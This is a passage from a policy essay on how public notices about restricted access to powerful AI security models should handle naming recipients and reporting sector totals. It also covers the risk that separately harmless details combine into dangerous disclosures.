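De Mooy points out that systems of interacting AI agents are harder to assess, because a model may fall below the capability threshold when testers run it alone but do much better when several copies share tools and memory. A notice should therefore describe the general set-up that testers used, and the company should ask for a new review before selling a much more powerful set-up.

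### Naming the recipients

A thief may choose to break into a small water company with access to Lantern rather than attack Northfield directly. That is a good reason to delay publishing some names, but companies have already chosen to publish others. Anthropic named 11 partners for Mythos Preview, and OpenAI's *Accelerating the cyber defense ecosystem that protects us all* (2026) named the first organisations in the company's trusted access programme, from open-source security teams to large businesses. Attackers already know that banks and security companies have valuable systems, so naming them adds little risk.

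Publishing only totals by sector keeps the names of smaller recipients private but can hide favouritism. In the example of the two political parties, readers could see the problem if the record listed "political organisations: 1", but not if it listed "other organisations: 1". The decision-maker should publish the categories before anyone applies and not change them afterwards.

Delayed naming eventually reveals who had access, but it may do so too late. A rival security company could lose customers during the six months before it learns the names, and an election could be over by then. The independent reviewer should therefore see the names immediately and be able to order earlier publication where competitors or political opponents are involved.

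A count of recipients leaves out the organizations they protect. TechInformed points out that OpenAI's approach could reach more small operators but puts more of the burden of oversight on intermediaries. If one of Lantern's 64 recipients used the model to protect 300 small clinics, the notice should also give the approximate number of clinics. An intermediary protecting that many clinics would also be an attractive target, so it should meet stricter security conditions than a recipient that only protects itself.

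### Harmless details that combine

A reader can sometimes work out a dangerous fact by combining several that are each safe on their own. Suppose 200 software products could contain a serious flaw that Lantern found. One document reveals that the product is used in hospitals, which leaves 40. Another reveals the country of its maker, which leaves six. The notice gives the date when the maker expects to finish a patch, and only one of the six has an update planned for that day, so the reader can identify the product.

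A related problem is that readers can compare successive notices with other public documents to guess which organisations have gained access, even if the notices don't name them. If the number of hospitals and medical suppliers with access rises from 11 to 12 in the week that a hospital advertises for staff with Lantern experience, a reader can guess that the hospital joined. An AI model that can search thousands of public documents makes such guesses easier.

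The office can reduce the risk by updating totals quarterly instead of weekly and by merging very small categories. The Willow notice groups companies with hospitals because a separate entry for one hospital might identify it. The office could also use standard review dates that aren't tied to any particular patch. But with quarterly figures, a sudden favour comes to light late, and a merged category can hide who got it.

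Biological details need stricter treatment because details from separate reports may together describe a method. One report might reveal the type of virus, another the laboratory step that beginners find hardest, and a third the kind of question on which a model gives unusually good help. A reviewer who examines each report separately could approve all three. Someone therefore has to check each new notice against earlier notices, system cards and public papers, including those from other companies.

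The argument about combinations can also justify almost any secrecy, because an official can always imagine another fact that would reveal a secret when combined with the one being released. In 1985 the Supreme Court let the CIA withhold the names of institutions that had taken part in its secret drug research, partly because the names could help someone identify individual researchers. The risk was real, but the names would also have helped people find out what the institutions had done.

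If the office wants to withhold a detail that is harmless on its own, it should therefore have to show the reviewer which other facts make the detail dangerous and how someone could plausibly combine them. If it can't show this for the number of refused applicants, for example, it should publish that number. Checking combinations takes time, especially when several developers publish in the same month, so the office should immediately publish the outcome, the appeal route and the expiry date, and withhold only the disputed detail until the reviewer has finished.
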